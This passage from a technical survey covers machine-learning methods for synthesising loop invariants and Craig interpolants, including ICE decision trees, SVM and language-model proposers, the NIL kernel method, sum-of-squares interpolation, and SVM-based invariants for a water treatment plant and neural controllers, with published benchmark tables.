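i·q² + (p + n − i)·q − p = 0.

With three good states, three bad ones and no implications, q is ½. Adding two implications raises q to about 0.58, because if the first state of an implication is good, the second must be too. The learner uses q instead of the observed share of good states when it measures how well a test sorts the samples. A simpler method penalises tests that separate the two states of an implication, unless the first falls in a mostly bad group and the second in a mostly good one.

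With either remedy, ICE-DT solved all of the more than 50 test programs within the one-minute limit per program. The solver-based learner timed out on five. On the others it took 244 seconds in total, compared with 57 and 49 for the two versions of ICE-DT. Three of the five timeouts were on program variants with three irrelevant variables added, which the trees mostly did not use.

These results also give context for the 2015 finding. The checker returned an implication only when it could find no positive or negative counterexample, yet about three quarters of the programs ended with at least one implication in the sample. Six programs appear in both studies. Krishna and colleagues solved them by running each program on many inputs, while ICE-DT with the penalty needed between 2 and 23 counterexamples for each. Running programs this small on many inputs can make implications unnecessary,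 but it can take a lot of computation.

### Later SVM learners

Researchers continued to use SVMs, with changes that aimed to give them better samples or a richer language. *Automatic Loop-invariant Generation and Refinement through Selective Sampling* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2017) addresses the samples. The accuracy of an SVM's boundary depends on having sampled states close to it, which random tests seldom produce. The paper's tool, ZILU, trains an SVM, generates more states chosen to improve the candidate, runs the program from those states to label them, and retrains. It calls the SMT solver only when the candidate stops changing.

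ZILU labels a state positive if it lies on a run that starts in a permitted state and ends correctly, and negative if the run starts in a forbidden state and ends in a failed assertion. Some states fit neither description because their run starts in a forbidden state but ends correctly. An invariant may contain or exclude these states. An implication could constrain them, whereas ZILU has to run the program again to get more labels.

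ZILU uses the SVM-I procedure of 2012 to learn conjunctions. To learn disjunctions, it groups the states by the path they take through the loop body, learns a formula for each group and joins the formulas with "or". On the programs it could read, ZILU proved more than Interproc, CPAchecker, InvGen and BLAST did, and selective sampling sometimes made refinement by the solver unnecessary. *Synthesizing Conjunctive and Disjunctive Linear Invariants by K-means++ and SVM* (2020) instead obtains disjunctions by sorting the good states into clusters and separating each cluster from all the bad states.

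Zhu, Magill and Jagannathan (2018), in *A Data-Driven CHC Solver*, allow an SVM to misclassify some samples and then correct its errors with more SVMs. They train the first SVM on all the samples, train another on the good states that the first got wrong, and continue until the half-spaces together classify every sample correctly. They join the half-spaces with "or" to include a good state that was left out, and with "and" to exclude a bad state that was let in.

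One of their examples is a variant of the program with constant x + y, in which y may also start at 0 and x must be nonzero after every pass. The procedure produces

x + y ≤ −1, or x + y ≥ 1, or (x − y ≥ −1 and x − y ≤ 1).

This formula classifies all the samples correctly but is not a safety invariant, because it includes (1,−2), from which one pass makes x zero. A correct invariant is "x and y are both at most 0, or both at least 0", which needs "and" as well as "or". The checker would have to supply (1,−2) as a new bad state before the learner could find this invariant.

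Half-spaces found in this way can have awkward coefficients, such as −10i − x + 5y + 6n + 7 ≥ 0, which the SVMs proposed for another program. Zhu and colleagues therefore pass the left-hand sides of the inequalities to a decision tree as features. The tree keeps those that separate the samples well and chooses new thresholds for them. This combines the SVM's ability to find slanted boundaries with the tree's tendency to produce short formulas, and the SVM no longer has to generate the whole invariant. The solver verified many C programs from the literature and a verification competition.

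### Finding the features

A decision tree can only combine the features it has. ICE-DT enumerates inequalities of a fixed form and, if these do not suffice, raises the limit on their constants. This becomes slow with many variables or unusual coefficients. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl, 2022) instead derives the features from the samples. It covers the good states with convex regions, merges regions as long as the result contains no bad state, and respects the implications. The sides of the regions become the features.

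These regions would make poor candidates because they are usually bounded on all sides, while invariants often extend to infinity. The tree leaves out unnecessary sides. The method solved significantly more problems from the 2019 SyGuS competition for program-synthesis tools than three other solvers or Bouajjani and colleagues' own version of the original ICE-DT.

Irrelevant variables also make learning harder, because each one adds features and gives the learner more ways to fit the samples by accident. In *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference*, Bhatia, Padhi and colleagues (2019) first train a classifier that must make no errors and use as few variables as possible. They then search for an invariant over only that classifier's variables. In one program with five variables, the classifier does not use y, even though the assertion mentions it, and the final invariant is "i ≥ 0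 and i ≤ j and k ≥ 0". On more than 400 problems from the same competition, their tool solved 20% more than LoopInvGen, which had won the invariant track in 2017 and 2018.

### Language models as proposers

All these learners use only the values of variables. A language model can also use the program's text. From the line "x = x + 2", it can suggest that x stays even, though no one has listed remainders as a feature. But language models often get part of an invariant right and the rest wrong.

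LimICE, a tool that Fan, Yu and colleagues presented in July (*LimICE*, 2026), therefore prompts the model only for short formulas without "and" or "or". A search procedure combines them into lemmas, partial invariants that the tool proves one after another. The loop from the first section shows why this helps. By itself, x ≥ 0 fails consecution because of states with negative y. But y ≥ 0 passes, and once the tool has accepted it, those states are excluded and x ≥ 0 passes too.

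Each new lemma must contain all the positive counterexamples, satisfy the remaining implications and exclude at least one negative counterexample. An SMT solver then checks it for all states. After accepting a lemma, LimICE drops the negative counterexamples that the lemma excludes and the implications whose first state it excludes, so the next lemma has fewer constraints to satisfy. If the lemmas do not yet prove the program safe, the tool can prompt the model with them to suggest what is missing. When the search finds no new candidate, ICE-DT tries to complete the invariant from the remaining counterexamples.

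Fan and colleagues tested LimICE on three sets of linear arithmetic problems, 367 in total, with a ten-minute limit per problem. Clause2Inv and LaM4Inv also combine a language model with a checker, and ICE-DT-Interval is a faster descendant of ICE-DT. All the language-model methods used DeepSeek V3.2.

| Method | First set (133) | Second set (180) | New set (54) | Total (367) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
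| LimICE | 133 | 179 | 37 | 349 |
| Clause2Inv | 119 | 170 | 22 | 311 |
| LaM4Inv | 111 | 163 | 18 | 292 |
| ICE-DT-Interval | 128 | 123 | 12 | 263 |
| ICE-DT | 128 | 111 | 8 | 247 |
| LoopInvGen | 103 | 104 | 0 | 207 |
| Model alone, asked for whole invariants | 70 | 117 | 8 | 195 |

LimICE solved 47 of the 50 nonlinear problems, and ICE-DT-Interval solved 16. The model alone did worse than the older tree learners on the linear problems, so much of the gain comes from the search and the checker's counterexamples. But DeepSeek V3.2 is weaker than the best models of 2026, and 195 is little evidence of what those could do alone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the test programs are generally simpler than real software.

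Decision trees still contribute. Adding ICE-DT to a basic version of LimICE raised the number of linear problems it solved from 322 to 339. With a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LimICE solved 326 linear problems, 39 of which ICE-DT completed. In one program, x counts up and y counts down, both modulo 10, while z counts the passes since they were last equal. The model's formulas led to five lemmas, and ICE-DT supplied the missing bound, that y + z is at most 4 when y ≤ 4 and at most 10 otherwise. The counterexamples determine such numbers, and Fan and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to fitting them precisely.

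None of the eight existing tools in the comparison learns with an SVM, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well SVMs would do. The indirect evidence is unfavourable, because LimICE solved 102 more linear problems than ICE-DT, which handles implications and mixes "and" with "or", while a plain SVM can do neither. For programs whose source code is available, an SVM is now hard to justify as the main proposer. It could still supply slanted inequalities to a tree, as in Zhu and colleagues' solver, when the right coefficients appear in the data but not in the program text.

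## Polynomial interpolants from kernel methods, 2019

Most of the learners described so far produce flat boundaries. These suit programs that only add and subtract, but programs that multiply variables often need curved ones, as do most physical systems. Sharma and colleagues handled a few non-linear programs in 2012, but only where a linear formula was enough.

*NIL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) allows curved boundaries. Its algorithm, also called NIL, trains an SVM with a polynomial kernel and returns a single polynomial inequality, which can replace several half-spaces. On the number line, SVM-I could not separate the good points 0 and 2 from the bad points 1 and 3, but the cubic inequality (x − 0.5)(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5) < 0 separates them.

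### How NIL works

NIL takes two formulas A and B over the real numbers, built from polynomial equations and inequalities, and a maximum degree m. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Check that A and B contradict each other. If some point satisfies both, no interpolant exists and NIL stops.
2. Scatter random points over a bounded range. Keep those that satisfy A as good points and those that satisfy B as bad points, and drop the coordinates of variables that A and B do not share. Random points almost never satisfy an equation, so for formulas with equations an exact solver supplies the points.
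3. Train an SVM on the samples. If it finds no boundary, no polynomial inequality of degree m or less is an interpolant, and NIL stops.
4. Check, for all real numbers, that A implies the candidate and that B contradicts it. If both hold, return the candidate.
5. Otherwise, find points where the candidate fails, add them to the samples and go back to step 3.

The kernel in step 3 is (βxᵀx′ + θ)^m, where xᵀx′ is the inner product of two points. It generalizes the quadratic kernel in the first section. The number β sets the scale, and a larger θ gives the lower powers more influence. With two variables and m = 7, there are 36 features. The SVM returns a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each support vector, and NIL can expand this sum into an ordinary polynomial.

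Step 4 uses quantifier elimination, an exact procedure for deciding statements about all real numbers. NIL calls Mathematica's Reduce command, which relies on cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This technique divides the space into cells in which no polynomial from the formulas changes sign. Each formula therefore has the same truth value throughout a cell, so testing one point per cell is enough.

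### A parabola and a cosine

Let A be y ≥ x² and let B be y ≤ −cos x + 0.8. NIL returned the interpolant

15x² < 4 + 20y

in 12.7 seconds. It is easy to confirm by hand. If A holds, then 20y ≥ 20x², so 4 + 20y is at least 4 + 20x², which is more than 15x². If B holds, then 4 + 20y is at most 20(1 − cos x). Since 1 − cos x never exceeds x²/2, this is at most 10x², so the inequality is false.

The same argument works with any number from 10 to 20 in place of 15, but with no others. The SVM maximises the margin, which favours middle values like 15, but it measures the margin in feature space, so hitting the exact midpoint is partly luck. The constant 4 cannot be any larger, because the boundary already touches B at (0, −0.2) and only the strict inequality excludes that point.

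Gao and Zufferey had published a different method in 2016, which divides the space into boxes and builds the interpolant from them. For this example it produced a formula with four parts:

- y > 1.8, or
- 0.59 ≤ y ≤ 1.8 and −1.35 ≤ x ≤ 1.35, or
- 0.09 ≤ y < 0.59 and −0.77 ≤ x ≤ 0.77, or
- y ≥ 0 and −0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.3.

To find the formula, the method needed bounds on both variables, such as −π ≤ x ≤ π and −0.2 ≤ y ≤ π², though the formula happens to be correct outside those bounds too. Boxes work poorly when the gap between two curved regions is narrow or infinitely long. Chen and colleagues note that the box method would need infinitely many pieces for one of NIL's test cases, in which two parallel parabolas bound the regions.

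### When NIL is sure to stop

NIL never returns a wrong interpolant, because step 4 covers all real numbers, but it may not return one at all. Chen and colleagues prove that it does if the regions described by A and B are both bounded and some polynomial of degree m or less separates them with a positive margin γ. This margin is the width of an empty band between the regions in feature space.

The samples lie inside the regions, so the SVM can always find a band at least γ wide, and its boundary stays at least γ/2 away from every sample. A counterexample lies on the wrong side of that boundary, so it is at least γ/2 away from every earlier sample with the same label. A bounded region can hold only finitely many points that far apart, which proves that the number of counterexamples is finite.

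Without a positive margin, the checker may keep refuting candidates forever. Let A be −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, let B be 0 < x ≤ 1, and let m be 1. Suppose the good samples include 0, and let b be the smallest bad sample. The SVM puts the boundary at b/2, but B contains points between 0 and b/2, so the checker refutes this candidate and every later one.

If the regions are unbounded, the counterexamples can move farther and farther out. For example, let A be y ≥ 1 and B be y ≤ 0, so that the regions are 1 apart. A straight boundary between them must be exactly horizontal, because any tilt eventually takes it into one of the regions. Each distant counterexample reduces the tilt, but finitely many are not guaranteed to remove it.

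A variant of the algorithm takes a tolerance δ, and its checker reports only counterexamples that lie at least δ beyond the boundary. Consecutive counterexamples are then at least δ apart, whatever the margin, so the variant always stops on bounded regions. In the example with regions that meet at 0, with δ = 0.01, the search ends once b/2 is at most 0.01. The result is only an approximate interpolant, since it still accepts the points of B between 0 and b/2. A verifier could try it as a candidate invariant, but would have to check it against the unsafe states again.

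Another variant needs neither a margin nor bounded regions, because after each run it halves δ and doubles the size of the box that confines the search. If an interpolant of degree m or less exists, the candidates converge to an interpolant, in the sense that every point in the interior of either region ends up on the correct side and stays there. Each candidate may still be wrong somewhere, and the theorem gives no bound on how long any given point takes.

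### Twenty test cases

Chen and colleagues implemented only the basic algorithm and ran it on 20 pairs of formulas, some from earlier papers and some of their own. It found an interpolant for all 19 pairs that have a polynomial one. In the remaining pair, A requires sin x to be above 0.6 and B requires it to be at most 0.4. A polynomial separating them would have to change sign infinitely often, but a nonzero polynomial of degree m has at most m zeros. For the same reason, no polynomial can express "x is even" for all integers.

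The table lists some of the cases that NIL solved.

| Case | Shared variables | Degree | Interpolant | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (discs inside larger holes) | 2 | 4 | long polynomial | 0.33 |
| CAV13-4 (from a program) | 2 | 1 | 2xa + 4ya > 5 | 3.10 |
| IJCAR16-2 (quadratic inequalities) | 2 | 1 | x₁ < x₂ | 12.33 |
| TACAS16 (the parabola and cosine) | 2 | 2 | 15x² < 4 + 20y | 12.71 |
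| CAV13-3 (an accelerating car) | 1 | 1 | v < 49.5 | 40.63 |
| Ultimate (interlocking curved regions) | 2 | 7 | long polynomial | 48.82 |
| Twisted (curved regions with hidden variables) | 2 | 4 | long polynomial | 140.62 |
| CAV13-2 (surfaces in space) | 3 | 4 | long polynomial | 3,857.89 |

The car example shows how such a formula becomes an invariant. In each step the program adds 0.0005(1000 − 0.5418v²) to the velocity v, and v must never reach 49.61. Formula A describes one step from a velocity below 49.61, and B describes a new velocity of 49.61 or more. NIL's interpolant is v < 49.5. It also satisfies consecution, because a step from 49.5 leads to about 49.34 and a step from any lower velocity leads to a lower result. So if the car starts below 49.5, it never reaches 49.61. Like the 2012 procedure, NIL does not check consecution.

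Eight of the 20 cases succeed only after NIL rounds the coefficients. An SVM computes with floating-point numbers, so a coefficient that should be 1/3 may come out as 0.3333. NIL finds the simple fraction nearby with rational recovery, which writes the number as a continued fraction and drops the tiny last term, so 0.3333 = 1/(3 + 1/3333) becomes 1/3. In one of the eight cases, A is y > x² and B is y ≤ x². These regions share an edge, so the boundary must be exactly y = x², and any error in the coefficients makes the candidate wrong. Even when there is a gap between the regions, as with parallel parabolas, an error of 0.0001 in the coefficient of x² moves the boundary by one unit at x = 100 and by more farther out, until it crosses the gap.

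Rounding therefore helps when the regions have no margin between them or are unbounded, the two cases that the termination theorem does not cover. It is not guaranteed to work in these cases, since it works only if the right coefficients are simple fractions. Rounding also shortens the formulas, which speeds up the exact check. In CAV13-4, NIL returned a linear inequality, while an earlier method returned a cubic polynomial with ten terms.

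The margin also makes the result robust to small changes in the problem. In the Face example, A consists of two discs of radius 1, and B surrounds them, with a hole of radius 3 around each disc. When Chen and colleagues let these radii vary by up to 0.5, NIL found one polynomial of degree 4 that is correct for every variation.

In 2021 Chen published logs of the tool's runs in a notebook also titled *NIL*. The first candidate for Face was correct. Twisted took five candidates and Ultimate six, and each failed candidate produced about 30 new counterexamples. In the last failed round of Ultimate, most of the counterexamples clustered around the point (−1.85, 0.616), a corner of A where two circles meet. The final polynomial differed only slightly from the one before it.

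### The price of an exact check

NIL performs quantifier elimination in every round. The worst-case time for this step grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, including those that A and B do not share. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, is 16 for two variables, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the method practical only for small problems. CAV13-2, which has three variables, took more than an hour.

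Quantifier elimination could also produce an interpolant without any learning, by removing the unshared variables from A. But the result can be as complicated as A, and it is the strongest interpolant, so it has the overfitting problem described earlier. Another option is to use quantifier elimination to solve for the unknown coefficients of a polynomial. At degree 7 with two variables, this adds 36 unknowns, far too many for the procedure. NIL computes the coefficients with the SVM, so they are already known when it applies quantifier elimination.

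Chen and colleagues also tried the SMT solver Z3, which had checked the linear candidates of 2012, but it could not handle their non-linear queries, particularly those with large coefficients. Such queries are common because an SVM's coefficients are often awkward fractions. Chen and colleagues suggested two remedies. One is a variant of quantifier elimination that is only singly exponential but applies only under certain geometric conditions. The other is to use less computationally demanding tests based on sums of squares, with the full elimination as a fallback.

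### Interpolants that come with a proof

Sums of squares can also replace the learner. In the same year, Gan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation*, computed the interpolant together with an algebraic proof that it is correct. Let A consist of inequalities fᵢ ≥ 0 and B of inequalities gⱼ ≥ 0. The method looks for a polynomial h such that

h − 1 = σ₀ + σ₁f₁ + σ₂f₂ + …
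−h − 1 = τ₀ + τ₁g₁ + τ₂g₂ + …

where every σ and every τ is a sum of squares of polynomials and so is never negative. If A holds, the right-hand side of the upper equation is at least 0, so h is at least 1. If B holds, the lower equation shows that h is at most −1. The inequality h > 0 is therefore an interpolant, and the two equations are the proof.

For example, let A be y − x² ≥ 0 and B be −y − 1 ≥ 0. The polynomial h = 2y + 1 works, because h − 1 = 2(y − x²) + 2x² and −h − 1 = 2(−y − 1). The interpolant is y > −½. The unknown coefficients of h, the σs and the τs enter these equations linearly, so the search is a semidefinite program. This is a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The method does not require samples, rounds or counterexamples.

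Gan and colleagues prove that a polynomial interpolant exists if A and B contradict each other and suitably bound all their variables. This covers regions excluded by earlier semidefinite methods, which required A and B to have the same variables or allowed only a special class of quadratic inequalities. The proof does not determine what degree h will need, so a user has to try one degree after another.

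The software solves the program numerically, so the resulting equations hold only approximately, and Gan and colleagues add a separate check to rule out errors. For a harder problem related to Twisted, their method found a polynomial of degree 10, which they confirmed with Reduce, the command NIL also uses. The solver dReal, which Gao and Zufferey's method uses, gave no usable answer. Its newer version had produced no output after 20 hours.

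So both approaches can end in an exact check. NIL's candidate formula must pass one in every round, while the semidefinite method produces a formula that already satisfies its conditions up to numerical error. But NIL also accepts some formulas with functions such as cosine, and its proof of correctness does not depend on finding sums of squares. The semidefinite method is restricted by that dependence, since some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. One example is the Motzkin polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is still not a sum of squares after adding 1.

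Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation over Unbounded Domains by Separating Semialgebraic Sets*, removed the need for bounded variables. They add one coordinate and map the whole space onto half of a unit sphere, so distant points land near its rim. The regions on the sphere are bounded, so the theorem of Gan and colleagues applies to them. Translating the result back gives an interpolant function of the form h₁(x) + h₂(x)√(‖x‖² + 1), where h₁ and h₂ are polynomials.

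This works if the two regions also stay apart on the rim, meaning they must not extend to infinity in the same direction. Parallel parabolas violate this condition because their edges approach the same point of the rim. The existence theorem therefore does not cover NIL's test case, even though that case has a simple polynomial interpolant.

Wu and colleagues adapted Ultimate by replacing its circles with fourth-degree curves and making the regions unbounded. Their program found an interpolant of degree 7 in 0.16 seconds, while NIL had taken 48.8 seconds on the original. The comparison is rough because the formulas and computers differ and the 0.16 seconds exclude the final confirmation in Mathematica. Even so, there is now little reason to prefer the SVM for polynomial problems of this size.

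### Exact interpolants from an SMT solver

In *Interpolation and Model Checking for Nonlinear Arithmetic*, published two years after NIL, Jovanović and Dutertre (2021) presented the first complete interpolation procedure for polynomial formulas over the real numbers and built it into the SMT solver Yices2.

Like NIL, their procedure learns from individual points, but it generalises from them by algebra. It takes a solution of B and checks whether A has a solution with the same values of the shared variables. Suppose A is x² + y² < 2, only x is shared, and B has a solution with x = 2. No value of y satisfies A when x = 2, and the solver finds that the same is true whenever x > √2. The procedure adds the condition x ≤ √2 to B, which removes every solution with x > √2, and looks for another solution. When B has no solutions left, the added conditions form the interpolant.

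The conditions use only polynomials from a finite list derived from A, so the procedure always stops. It does not need bounded regions, a margin, or a user-chosen degree. Its drawback is that the interpolants can be complicated. On an example from Gan and colleagues, the semidefinite method returned one polynomial of degree 2. The interpolant from Yices2 had 12 clauses, each with six to eight constraints, over 16 different polynomials, and it followed the corners of A closely.

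Jovanović and Dutertre also tested their procedure inside a model checker, the setting that matters for invariants. With a limit of one hour per problem, it solved 82 of 114 non-linear problems, proving 59 systems safe and finding errors in 23. IC3-NRA, a tool that approximates polynomials by linear formulas, solved 73. A basic method that does not search for invariants solved 48 and failed on 36 of the 59 safe systems, so many of the safety proofs needed something the interpolants supplied. Chen and colleagues reported tests of NIL only on single pairs of formulas.

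One of the problems turns the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality into a program. Three sums start at 0, and each step picks numbers x and y and adds xy to S₁, x² to S₂ and y² to S₃. The claim is that S₁² ≤ S₂S₃ always holds. This formula fails consecution by itself. The values S₁ = 1 and S₂ = S₃ = −1 satisfy it, but a step with x = 1 and y = 0 makes S₂ zero and the formula false. Adding S₂ ≥ 0 and S₃ ≥ 0 gives an inductive invariant, and the model checker proved the claim in one second.

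### Neural interpolants and the remaining limits

In 2022 Lin, Ding and colleagues combined NIL's loop with deep learning, using a neural network as the interpolant. A network can represent more shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree, but Wu and colleagues point out that this method, like NIL, depends on quantifier elimination to guarantee convergence. Quantifier elimination is the step that takes the most computation.

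The number of variables remains the main obstacle. Jovanović and Dutertre's solver builds single cells of the decomposition as it needs them, which avoids much of the work, but it still failed to solve 32 of the 114 problems. Semidefinite programs grow more slowly, but still too fast for large systems. Writing a polynomial of degree 8 as a sum of squares requires a matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 1,001 rows for ten. Jovanović and Dutertre add that numerical errors make these methods hard to use in formal verification, and Wu and colleagues describe storing numerical interpolants and controlling their errors as unfinished work.

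*Learning Simple Interpolants for Linear Integer Arithmetic*, a 2025 conference paper, returns to simpler arithmetic. It uses a learned model to guide Z3 towards shorter formulas, but only for linear constraints on integers. Rümmer also treats arithmetic interpolation only for linear formulas. No procedure can decide every formula with functions such as sine and cosine, so an exact check is possible only in special cases like the parabola and cosine above.

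## Support vector machines on physical systems, 2016 to 2020

The checkers described so far all work from formulas that define every step of the system, which many physical systems lack. The control programs of a water plant may be short and readable, but the plant's behavior also depends on pumps, pipes and valves whose exact equations nobody has written down. Researchers who trained SVMs on physical systems took their good and bad examples from simulations or sensors, and usually ran further simulations in place of a proof.

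### Bad examples from altered control programs

Secure Water Treatment is a small working purification plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. It treats water in six stages, each with its own controller, and produces about five gallons of drinking water a minute. The controllers run conventional code made up of nested if-statements without loops. An attacker who altered this code or forged messages on the plant's network could run a pump dry or make a tank overflow. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2016) set out to detect such interference from the water levels.

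A plant in normal operation provides only examples of normal behaviour. Chen, Poskitt and Sun obtained abnormal examples by mutation, a software-testing technique that introduces small errors into copies of a program. In a pilot on a simulator of the plant, they altered the control code by hand and kept six mutants that changed the water levels. An SVM then distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour with 98.41% accuracy, using one linear inequality in ten numbers: the levels of five tanks at one moment and 250 milliseconds later.

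Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, automated the procedure:

1. Run the original simulator for 30 minutes from each of 20 starting configurations and record the tank levels every 5 milliseconds. Each pair of readings 250 milliseconds apart is a good example.
2. Make mutants, each with one random change to one control program, such as "or" in place of "and". Run them from the same configurations.
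3. For each pair of readings from a mutant, start the original simulator at the first reading and run it for 250 milliseconds. If it ends at a different second reading, the pair is a bad example. If not, the change had no effect, so discard the pair.
4. Draw about as many bad examples as there are good ones. Train on 70% of all the examples and test on the rest.

Only 91 of the 700 mutants had any physical effect. The data contained 1.68 million pairs. Chen, Poskitt and Sun trained one SVM with a flat boundary, one with a polynomial kernel of degree 3 and one with a radial kernel. A radial kernel has the form K(x, x′) = exp(−ν‖x − x′‖²), where ν is positive. Its value is close to 1 when x and x′ are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so the nearest training examples largely determine how the SVM labels a point. An SVM with this kernel can have a boundary of almost any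 shape.

| Boundary | Accuracy | Normal pairs accepted (sensitivity) | Abnormal pairs rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 63.34% | 66.44% | 60.23% |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 67.10% | 74.92% | 51.67% |
| Radial | 91.05% | 99.28% | 82.82% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the flat boundary that had seemed nearly perfect in the pilot did poorly once the mutants were more varied. The polynomial row contains an error. The other two rows fit equal numbers of normal and abnormal pairs, but with equal numbers the polynomial row's two rates would give an accuracy of 63.3%, not the one reported. The radial kernel scores far higher regardless of this error.

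The radial SVM reached 63% with 300 mutants and 90% with 500, but hardly improved after 600. Changing the interval between readings from 100 to 300 milliseconds made almost no difference.

These accuracies probably overstate the SVM's performance somewhat. Successive pairs from a run start only 5 milliseconds apart, so a random split puts near-copies of the training pairs into the test set, which helps a radial kernel more than a flat boundary. Attacks that were not used in training are a better test of the SVM.

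Chen, Poskitt and Sun tested the SVM on 55 attacks and counted an attack as detected if the SVM rejected more than 85% of the pairs that followed it. Fifteen were network attacks from an existing benchmark, such as opening a valve or reporting a false water level. The SVM detected 13 of these at once. In the other two, the attacker shifted a reported level by 1 millimetre per second, and the SVM detected the attack only when the false reading made a controller switch a valve or pump. The remaining 40 attacks were new mutants. The SVM detected 32 of them, and the eight it missed had barely changed the water levels. In total, it detected 47 of the 55 attacks, or 85%.

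The result depends on two favourable conditions. The monitor still received the true level when an attacker falsified a sensor reading. The code attacks were also random changes, while a real attacker could look for changes that the monitor tends to miss.

### A statistical test in place of a proof

Chen, Poskitt and Sun call their classifier an invariant, meaning a condition that holds throughout normal operation, not an inductive invariant. The classifier takes pairs of readings as input, so it describes a set of steps, roughly the transition relation of the unaltered plant. They did not specify an unsafe set, so if the original control code could make a tank overflow, the steps leading to the overflow would count as normal.

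They validated the classifier with statistical model checking, which runs a system many times and tests a hypothesis about how often a property holds. Their hypothesis was that the classifier accepts normal pairs with an accuracy of at least 91.04%, the overall accuracy of the SVM they had trained with 600 mutants. The sequential probability ratio test decides such questions without fixing the number of samples in advance. It compares two possible accuracies, one just above the threshold and one just below, by keeping a running ratio of how well each explains the results so far.

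Suppose the two accuracies are 92% and 90%. Each correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.02, and each wrong one by 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. With the 5% error bounds that Chen, Poskitt and Sun chose, the classifier passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. A classifier that is right 99.28% of the time would typically pass after about 150 pairs.

Chen, Poskitt and Sun ran the test five times, each time on normal data from a new starting configuration, and the classifier always passed. It was almost certain to pass, because the threshold came from its accuracy on normal and abnormal pairs together, while the test used only normal pairs, which it classifies much more accurately. They point out that a classifier that labels everything normal would also count as an invariant, though a useless one.

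An invariant in the logical sense must hold without exception, but the study's SVM rejects 0.72% of normal pairs. The simulator produces 200 pairs a second, so a healthy plant would violate the supposed invariant more than once a second on average. A monitor can tolerate this by raising an alarm only when most of the recent pairs look abnormal.

Chen, Poskitt and Sun acknowledge that rare but normal behaviour may be missing from both the training runs and the validation runs. In 2016 they also proposed symbolic execution, which follows every path through the control code using symbols in place of sensor values. But the classifier relates readings 250 milliseconds apart, so this analysis would need a model of the water, and they had only an approximate one. In 2018 they concluded that the classifiers would first have to become simpler.

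### Safe starting states for a neural controller

Classifiers can also learn the boundary of safe behaviour, rather than the boundary of normal behaviour that the mutants were used to find. The training data come from simulating the system from many starting states and labelling each state by the outcome of its run. Kozarev, Topcu and colleagues (2016), in *Case Studies in Data-Driven Verification of Dynamical Systems*, applied this approach to aircraft models and reinforcement learning problems, among others. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, reduced the number of simulations by running each new one from the state where the result was expected to change the classifier most. They presented the method as an alternative to barrier certificates, which give proofs but can be hard to find and can leave out much of the true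 safe set.

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, applied an SVM to a closed loop with a neural controller. Their network imitates model predictive control, which at each step solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of future inputs that respects all limits, then applies only the first input. For a linear plant, engineers can compute the solution for every state in advance, but the result is a large table of regions, each with its own linear rule.

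One plant was a pair of masses joined by springs, and the other was an inverted pendulum on a cart. Both have four state variables. The exact controller for the masses has 2,317 regions and takes 692 kilobytes of memory. A ReLU network with six hidden layers of six neurons each took 1.9 kilobytes and needed only 1.5% longer on average to bring the masses to rest. But the network only approximates the exact controller, so it may violate constraints that the exact controller satisfies.

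Karg and Lucia simulated the system with its neural controller from 20,000 starting states. They labelled a start good if the run stayed within all limits for a fixed number of steps, and trained an SVM with a radial kernel on the labels, allowing some misclassified training points with a penalty. For comparison, they also fitted an ellipsoid that had to exclude every start labelled bad. They then used 40,000 new runs to count each learned set's false positives, meaning starts inside the set that led to a violation.

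| Plant | Learned set | Share of the exact controller's good starts inside the set | False positives | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Ellipsoid | 70.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Masses | SVM | 98.3% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Pendulum | Ellipsoid | 53.3% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Pendulum | SVM | 83.1% | 1.8% | 95.1% |

The SVM's sets are much larger, partly because they include starts from which the neural controller fails. For the masses, the neural controller had only 97.7% as many good starts as the exact controller, but the SVM's set contains 98.3% of the exact controller's good starts, so the neural controller must fail from some of them.

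The last column holds with more than 99.9% confidence and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent test runs start inside the set, the probability that the observed success rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2·exp(−2nδ²).

For the SVM on the masses, the observed rate was 98.4% and the guaranteed rate is 96.9%, so δ is 0.015. About 17,000 runs are enough for 99.9% confidence at that δ. The ellipsoids had no failures, but their guarantees are below 100% because a finite number of runs can miss rare failures. Reducing δ to one in a million would take about 3.8 trillion runs. A bound designed for the case of no failures would need about 7 million, which is feasible for a fast simulator. Even then, an unsafe state would remain possible.

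The guarantee applies to a start drawn at random from the same distribution as the test starts. The simulated loop is deterministic, so any particular start either always succeeds or always fails. The guarantee also covers only the simulated steps. If runs last 100 steps and one of them would first break a limit at step 101 if it continued, its start counts as good. Its next state counts as bad, because from there the violation comes at step 100. Even a perfect classifier of good starts could therefore violate consecution.

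This approach has an advantage over a proof from equations. Its statistical guarantee holds even if the controller was designed with a simplified model of the plant, as long as the simulator used for testing is accurate. Karg and Lucia recommend a fallback controller for safety-critical uses.

Karg and Lucia also describe a stronger method that uses no classifier. It requires a control invariant set, which is a set of permitted states from each of which some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. At every step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to replace the network's output with the closest permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. If the linear model is right, the loop then satisfies consecution whatever the network outputs. Such a set is hard to find, which is partly why they proposed the statistical method.

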